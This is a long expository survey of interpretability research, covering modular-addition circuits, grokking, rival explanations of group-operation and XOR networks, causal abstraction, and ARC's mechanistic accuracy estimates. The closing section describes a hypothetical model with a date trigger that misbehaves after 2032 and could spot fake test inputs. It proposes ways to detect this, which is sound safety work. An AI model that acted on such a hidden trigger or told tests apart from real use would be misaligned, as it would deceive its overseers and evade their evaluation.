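Frequency 1 is enough to find the answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

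Writing out the table's 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while picking five of the 56 possible frequencies takes about 22. The second figure is too low for a fair comparison, because surprise accounting would also count what has to be true of the weights. "Add and take the remainder" would be shorter than either, but it does not describe what happens between input and output.

### How the team checked it

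Fourier analysis rewrites any pattern as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the weights that encode the input numbers a and b, they found only six frequencies of noticeable size. The later layers used five of these, the key frequencies. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency w. Along each of the ten matching directions, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations.

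The team tested whether the network depends on these waves by removing them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, the measure of error minimised during training. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the logits that the description leaves out seems to be mostly noise. When the team removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

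Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer produce approximately the right products of sines and cosines, and that replacing these neurons with exact formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But they did not explain how neurons that only add up their inputs and turn negative results into zero can produce those products.

### An algorithm that forms before accuracy jumps

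Networks trained on this task show a delay that researchers call grokking. They soon get all their training examples right but do badly on unseen pairs. Their accuracy on unseen pairs rises to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This sudden rise doesn't by itself show that the network learned to add suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the error with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the wave algorithm begins to work. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

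For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss, which means the network is memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, although the error on unseen pairs hardly changes. The network then loses its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises sharply. The team attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the wave algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked.

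A table of about 3,830 memorised sums describes the early network well, and an algorithm describes the final one. In between, the network contains both, which its test accuracy does not reveal. However, the measures can't forecast the jump. The team had to take the five frequencies from the finished network and had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that much of the structure exists even in networks that never learn to add. The researchers trained MLPs on data with so many wrong answers that the networks' accuracy was only 0.40%. They read the phase of each wave (its starting position) from the weights and built idealised networks with the same phases, which reached 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That may go too far, because the researchers supplied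 the clean waves themselves. The result shows that the phases contain the necessary information, but not that the original network could use it.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the algorithm to guide network design. It restricts a network's architecture to make it hard to memorise sums without waves, with the aim of skipping the memorisation phase.

### The clock and the pizza

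The wave algorithm requires multiplying two inputs. Attention can help, because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar transformer to add modulo 59, with its attention fixed so that both numbers always got the same weight. The model still learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm. The paper calls this algorithm "pizza" and the wave algorithm "clock".

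The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. For 9 and 9, the midpoint is at 9, on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line that joins 3 and 9. Every sum has its own line through the centre, and the area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network only has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which are much easier for an MLP layer to compute than products.

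The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. The score for each candidate answer reflects this:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock algorithm's score. The distance shrinks to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

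The two algorithms therefore predict different logits, though both give the right answers. Zhong and colleagues took the network whose attention was fixed, restricted it to one circle at a time, and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with only its first circle and 91.4% with three. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so one circle can work for pairs that another handles poorly. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

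The team then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network could use. As they increased it, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level. A few seemed to combine the two. The two algorithms cover only some of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

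### How an MLP layer doubles an angle

In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, but the output requires the angle w(a + b), so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that it does only by running the layer on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how the doubling works.

Each neuron receives a wave with its own phase, φ, and sets the negative half to zero, an operation called ReLU. It then contributes to the logits through a second wave, whose phase is 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, adding up their contributions would give an integral with an exact solution:

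∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The real network has roughly a hundred neurons for each frequency, and each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

For the main network, this estimate differs from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues could also calculate an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running every input. That limit was much higher than the actual error, at 48% to 70%, because they could not efficiently calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, as the explanation requires.

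One result seemed to contradict the pizza account. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's complete logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula, although the network had no adjustable attention. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It raises the right answer's score where the pizza score is close to zero, so the total resembles the clock formula's output. Fitting formulas only to the outputs would therefore have led to the wrong algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra waves but thought they mattered little, since the network was 99.7% accurate without them.

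### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all carry out the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone rules out most of the candidates.

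A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, so the networks use an approximate version. A neuron responds when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on its frequency's circle. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so a few such groups are enough to identify one answer.

The team proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula gives four random frequencies as enough, modulo 113, for at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. It gives twelve for a modulus of a million, where the lookup table would have a trillion rows.

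To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They could generally replace first-layer neurons with exact waves without losing accuracy, but later transformer layers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that matched its factors, as the theory suggests.

If McCracken and colleagues are right, clock and pizza are two ways to implement one algorithm, much as repeated subtraction is one way to implement Euclid's method. The earlier distinction would still be valid, and the more detailed description is better for predicting a network's mistakes. The abstract description leaves out whether the network multiplies or takes midpoints, so we can't use it to predict which pairs of numbers will get weak scores.

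### Rival accounts of group operations

Modular addition forms a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every combination can be undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and there are 14,400 possible pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extended the wave algorithm to such groups. Matrices can describe the elements of any finite group, just as they can describe rotations of a circle, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The paper proposed that a network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer.

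Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one trivial case. Instead, a typical neuron tests a simple fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. If it does, the contributions of the two inputs cancel, so an active neuron means that object 1 is not in position 5. Tests for the 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any rearrangement.

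Stander and colleagues supported this with experiments on 128 networks. In 126 of them, accuracy stayed the same after they removed all neurons that did not fit the pattern. Replacing ReLU with absolute value reduced the loss. Their account predicts this improvement because absolute value distinguishes zero from everything else, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested these explanations with compact proofs. They turned the account by Stander and colleagues into a proof and applied it to 100 networks trained on S₅. The guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it did not explain what the ReLU step does.

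Wu and colleagues then proposed a third account. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors, and that the matrices only rearrange these vectors. For rearrangements of four objects, the vectors can be pictured as the corners of a tetrahedron, which swap positions when the tetrahedron is turned or reflected. Each neuron handles one pair of vectors. An idealised network of this kind treats all inputs alike, so a single run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one.

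This proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as brute force. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. These failures revealed real gaps in the explanation. When the team inspected those networks, many did not match the description, for example because they had no neurons for some pairs of vectors.

Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of weights has the structure they found exactly when it has both previously reported properties. The rival accounts made compatible observations about features but disagreed about how the neurons work together, and therefore about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute as their main example of why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations.

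It also shows how little some experiments can settle. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network that could not work as Stander's group described, and the results were still in the same direction. A loose guarantee does not disprove an account either, as with the proofs about the largest number.

### Why training finds waves

By 2026, researchers had found the same method in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that receives numbers as pictures and produces a picture of their sum. This generator also combines waves using the formulas for adding angles.

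*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on multiplication modulo p can be described with only a few frequencies if the numbers are ordered by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. This equals 3³, or 6, because 3⁶ is 1. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents. Earlier researchers had analysed the networks with waves suited to addition, which made the weights appear to use every frequency at once and suggested a less interpretable algorithm.

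Researchers are still studying how training arrives at waves. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), all frequencies initially compete within each neuron. The one that comes to dominate depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases align, and weight decay later removes what remains of the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that previous theory assumed waves from the outset, and that the fact that waves can solve the task does not explain why training finds them. It tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

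## XOR: many explanations of one small network pass the same tests

Different networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition, which helps explain why researchers described those networks differently. A single network with fixed weights can also have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

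The main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its complete lookup table has four rows. The network is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

At least two short algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

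| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Suppose someone claims that a network uses the first algorithm, with one neuron for "at least one" and another for "not both". The simplest test is ablation. Setting the "at least one" neuron to 0 should make the network output 0 for every input, which is wrong for two of the four inputs. But setting the "not both" neuron to 0 should have the same effect. So ablation can show that the network needs both neurons, but not which neuron computes which function.

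An interchange intervention can distinguish these explanations. The investigator runs the network on one input, the source, and records a neuron's activation. They then run the network on another input, the base, with the recorded activation substituted for the neuron's own. Suppose the base is 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1. If the neuron carries "at least one", the substitution changes its value from 0 to 1, and the output should change to 1. If it carries "not both", its value changes from 1 to 0, and the output should stay at 0.

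The four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the same swap. A neuron with no effect on the output would still score 11 out of 16, or 69%, as a candidate for "at least one", because only five of the swaps change the algorithm's answer.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm counts as implemented if there is a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the two match:

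translation of (network run with an intervention) = algorithm run with the translated intervention

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. The test is only informative if the algorithm has intermediate variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every black box has a trivial causal model that goes from input to output in one step, so a lookup table passes the test for every network.

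Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a related test that uses only swaps that should make no difference. If a neuron represents only whether at least one input is 1, its activation on 0, 1 should be interchangeable with its activation on 1, 0 or 1, 1. The investigator makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows, including random ones in the parts that are irrelevant under it, and checks whether the network behaves as before.

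### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they found a circuit and then interpreted it. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. If it still computed XOR perfectly, they went through it layer by layer and, for each neuron, looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations.

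Many neurons match more than one gate. A gate's value is only 0 or 1, but an activation can be any number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an activation counts as 1. One neuron in the first layer had its lowest activation for 1, 1 and its highest for 0, 0, with the other two inputs in between. This neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Each choice leads to different gates in the later layers.

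The second approach is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. This involves trying different groups of neurons as the location of each intermediate variable and keeping the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

For one network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only the two algorithms in the table above, and both passed, with 159 perfect mappings in total. In a second network, the team found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on it, and four passed.

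These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. One of the four formulas checks "at least one" and "not both", while another checks "neither" and "both". These two use the same neurons and differ only in which values count as 0 and 1. The other two add a redundant check. The first network is a more convincing example of disagreement, because no relabelling turns "at least one" into "only the first".

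XOR is also an extreme case. Its lookup table takes four bits, and picking one of 56 equally likely formulas takes almost six, so no formula could do better than the table under surprise accounting. Four bits of behaviour also provide very little evidence for telling the formulas apart.

### Larger networks and harder tasks

Larger networks had more explanations, even though they could solve such an easy task with only a small part of their neurons. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the team skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

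Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

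Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but two later papers looked for alternative explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several circuits for the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they implemented the same functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed responsible for a language model's answers and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

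### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to particular neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so other researchers allow more flexible maps. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of activations.

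A rotation is a linear map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
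- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for modern networks, but they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

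The proof works because every layer's activations still identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map contains a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

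Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to find, so the researchers trained maps of increasing complexity. One test used language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and had to work out that if Kristi gives something away, Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the researchers could still match the algorithm to them. With a complex enough map, the match was 100% accurate even for models with random weights.

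On the task of comparing pairs, however, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their most complex map was still too small.

Researchers who allow only linear maps assume in advance how the network stores information, which is part of what they want to find out. But if they allow any map, a perfect score is almost no evidence for the explanation being tested.

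### Replies and their costs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiment, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also miss anything a network stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model.

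The restriction also gives only limited protection. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings using only individual neurons and groups of neurons, without any rotation.

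Another option, preferring the simplest explanation, fails in a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Two neurons each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour, so a preference for small circuits rules out the pair and leaves a tie between two identical neurons. But only the pair predicts every intervention. If the input is 0 and someone sets the first neuron to 1, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only the second neuron cannot predict.

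In the XOR network, researchers can choose between the explanations by using better interventions, but not by comparing their simplicity. In a large network, however, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation, but even if they are right, researchers still need evidence to identify it.

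Geiger and colleagues respond to the dilemma by accepting that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some map, since anyone with the map can control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to find it. For instance, if a child uses the obvious algorithm to tell whether two pairs of shapes are alike, the child should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows.

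The maps found by Sutter and colleagues had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the maps' training data. The same kind of map had worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for random networks. So investigators have to decide how different the new inputs should be, which depends on what they think the task includes. Testing on new inputs can't help with XOR, because it has only four inputs.

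An easier precaution is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If an algorithm matches those just as well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned. This test can reveal when a match comes entirely from the map between the network and the algorithm, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than the random ones.

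Méloux and colleagues suggest that accepting several explanations may be fine if each one lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Explanations of a network don't always agree so well. In the example with two copying neurons, someone who trusted the circuit with only the second neuron would expect removing that neuron to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines the use of circuits as formal evidence about a model, also found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting all the explanations that fit. This is more honest than picking one, but a list of 45,543 interpretations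 would not help anyone understand a network with six hidden neurons.

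## Finding the second-largest number: can understanding beat sampling?

We can compare explanations of a network that pass the same tests by what each one lets us calculate. ARC wants to use an explanation to estimate how often the network is right, and hopes to match the accuracy of random sampling. It uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for an estimate that comes from reasoning about the weights rather than from test runs.

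The test cases are the trained networks in *AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable weights). ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

### Reading one number at a time

These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with d neurons reads n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, as follows:

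h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

logits = C hₙ

Here hₜ is the list of activations after t numbers, and ReLU again sets negative values to zero. The weights in b connect each new number to the neurons, those in A connect the neurons to one another, and those in C connect the neurons to the n logits. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. The network has d + d² + nd parameters, so one with two neurons that reads two numbers has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

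### Ten parameters: six regions to check

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a perfect 10-parameter network for this by hand, using only the weights +1 and −1. If we call its neurons P and Q, their activations after both numbers are:

P = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

Q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The logit for the first position is P − Q and the logit for the second is Q − P. For the numbers 3 and 5, P is 2 and Q is 0, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

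The trained network is almost the same. ARC first rescales its neurons so that the weights in b are exactly +1 and −1, which does not change the outputs. The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built network but different sizes. If x₀ is positive, the activations are:

P = ReLU(x₁ − a x₀)

Q = ReLU(c x₀ − x₁)

Here a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. If x₁ is greater than c x₀, only P is active and the network correctly chooses the first position. If x₁ is less than a x₀, only Q is active and it correctly chooses the second. Between these limits both neurons are active, and the answer depends on their relative contributions. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind. The six regions cover every pair of real numbers, which no lookup table could list.

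The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two regions where both neurons are active. There, the difference between the logits is p x₀ − q x₁, where p and q are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only if x₀ and x₁ are so close that this mismatch changes the answer.

We can work out how often this happens by drawing each pair of numbers as a point on a plane. The correct boundary between the two answers is the line x₀ = x₁. In both of these regions, the network's boundary is off by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, which makes about 1/2,048 of a radian in total. All directions from the centre are equally likely, so the error rate is this total divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs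 to be as precise.

The explanation also does well under surprise accounting:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which number has more influence in each of the four regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That both numbers have equal influence, to one part in 2¹¹, in each of the other two regions | 22 |
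| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so it adds almost no surprise to the total. The third row seems redundant, because its four results follow from the first two rows, but omitting it would only lower the total to 36. ARC thinks it plausible that training put about 40 bits of optimisation into the network, mostly to make the two influences nearly equal, so it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

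### Thirty-two parameters: using symmetry

Checking every region soon becomes impractical as networks grow. The first number can switch the neurons on or off in only two ways, depending on its sign, while each later number can do so in up to 2ᵈ ways, where d is the number of neurons. The 10-parameter network therefore has at most 2 × 4 = 8 combinations, of which six occur. A network with four neurons that reads three numbers has 32 parameters and up to 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 combinations.

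Symmetry can reduce the work. In the hand-built network for two numbers, changing the sign of both inputs swaps P and Q. For 3 and 5, P is 2 and Q is 0, while for −3 and −5, P is 0 and Q is 2. Checking the three regions where x₀ is positive therefore covers the other three as well. The explanation also becomes shorter, though it must state that the weights match as the symmetry requires.

The trained 32-parameter network is 98.5% accurate. Its symmetries are only approximate, so treating them as exact saves computation but introduces some error. ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different sets of symmetries and different amounts of computation, and both roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is now less sure that it fully understands the network, but it learned enough to help build a 99.99% accurate network by hand.

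### 432 parameters: features without an estimate

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The same counting gives an upper limit of 2¹⁴⁵ combinations. Many of these can't occur, but there are still too many regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for features instead.

After rescaling the neurons, ARC noticed a group that receives almost no input from the rest of the network. Three of its neurons approximately follow these rules at each step:

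new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(next number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − next number)

Suppose that neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if no number has been positive. When the next number arrives, neuron 2 takes the value of that old maximum, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. They now add up to the new maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so this holds at every step.

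Neuron 2 on its own is always one number behind. At the next step, neuron 6 compares this delayed maximum with the number that has just arrived, skipping the number in between. Since ReLU(u − x) is the same as max(u, x) − x, neuron 6 ends up with the largest of all the numbers except the second-to-last, minus the last number. Here are the activations for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 0.7:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 |
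|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neuron 6 ends at 0.5. Adding back the last number, 0.7, gives 1.2, the largest number apart from 2.0. Because 2.0 is the largest of all, 1.2 is the second-largest. ARC calls this feature a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 7 helps to produce another leave-one-out maximum in neuron 1, this time leaving out the third-to-last number.

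ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. It needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has, so the trained network can't be a copy of this design. The hand-built network shows that these features are enough to do the task well, but it doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

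ARC gives three reasons why it couldn't go much further. It has explained only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the others have denser connections. It has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The rules above are also approximations, with larger errors for more complex neurons. The features are a useful partial description, but ARC cannot yet use them to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

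### The test: squared error for a given amount of computation

In practice, ARC judges an estimate by how close it comes to the true accuracy for the computation it uses. For a network with accuracy p, the average squared error of sampling is p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs. At 95.3% accuracy, 100 runs give a typical error of 2.1 percentage points and 10,000 runs give 0.2. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs must therefore have a typical error of 0.2 points or less.

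A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. Training new networks from different random starting weights would be a better check but would take more compute. ARC would consider success on most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks a major breakthrough.

The test would be pointless if the estimate could itself rely on sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the difference with a network whose inputs are strings of n bits. Suppose a rough argument from the network's structure predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because it would include the 100 known results but keep the original prediction for every other input. A higher mechanistic estimate would require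 a reason why the other outputs should also be 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but says it can classify most cases with confidence.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimation algorithm, and for any weights, an explanation that is not much longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation and any error tolerance ε, the algorithm should satisfy two conditions:

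running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

These are the running time and error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The explanation could match both by stating the answer. ARC prevents this by having the algorithm answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

The intuition is that any surprising behaviour must either have a structural cause or come from something small enough to check. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough argument gives 50%. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Another is that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits,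 because the algorithm can check the combinations.

ARC says that an explanation of this kind could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because it is meant for another algorithm to use. It need not be a short algorithm or a list of features that a person can follow. But it does have to be possible to find, so under a more practical version of the principle, a second algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about as long as the training itself takes.

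The principle is still a conjecture, and the evidence so far comes mostly from random objects, which have little structure to explain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimate has to use structure that someone has pointed out.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Sampling takes little compute and works well for estimating a small network's accuracy, but it fails for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs have only a 0.1% chance of including such an input, but we should expect about ten catastrophes in ten billion uses. The risk could be much higher if the inputs change after testing, especially if someone searches for inputs that cause failures.

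Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising details such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible inputs are convincing. An estimator that could examine the model might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were active, without anyone having to find an input that activates them all.

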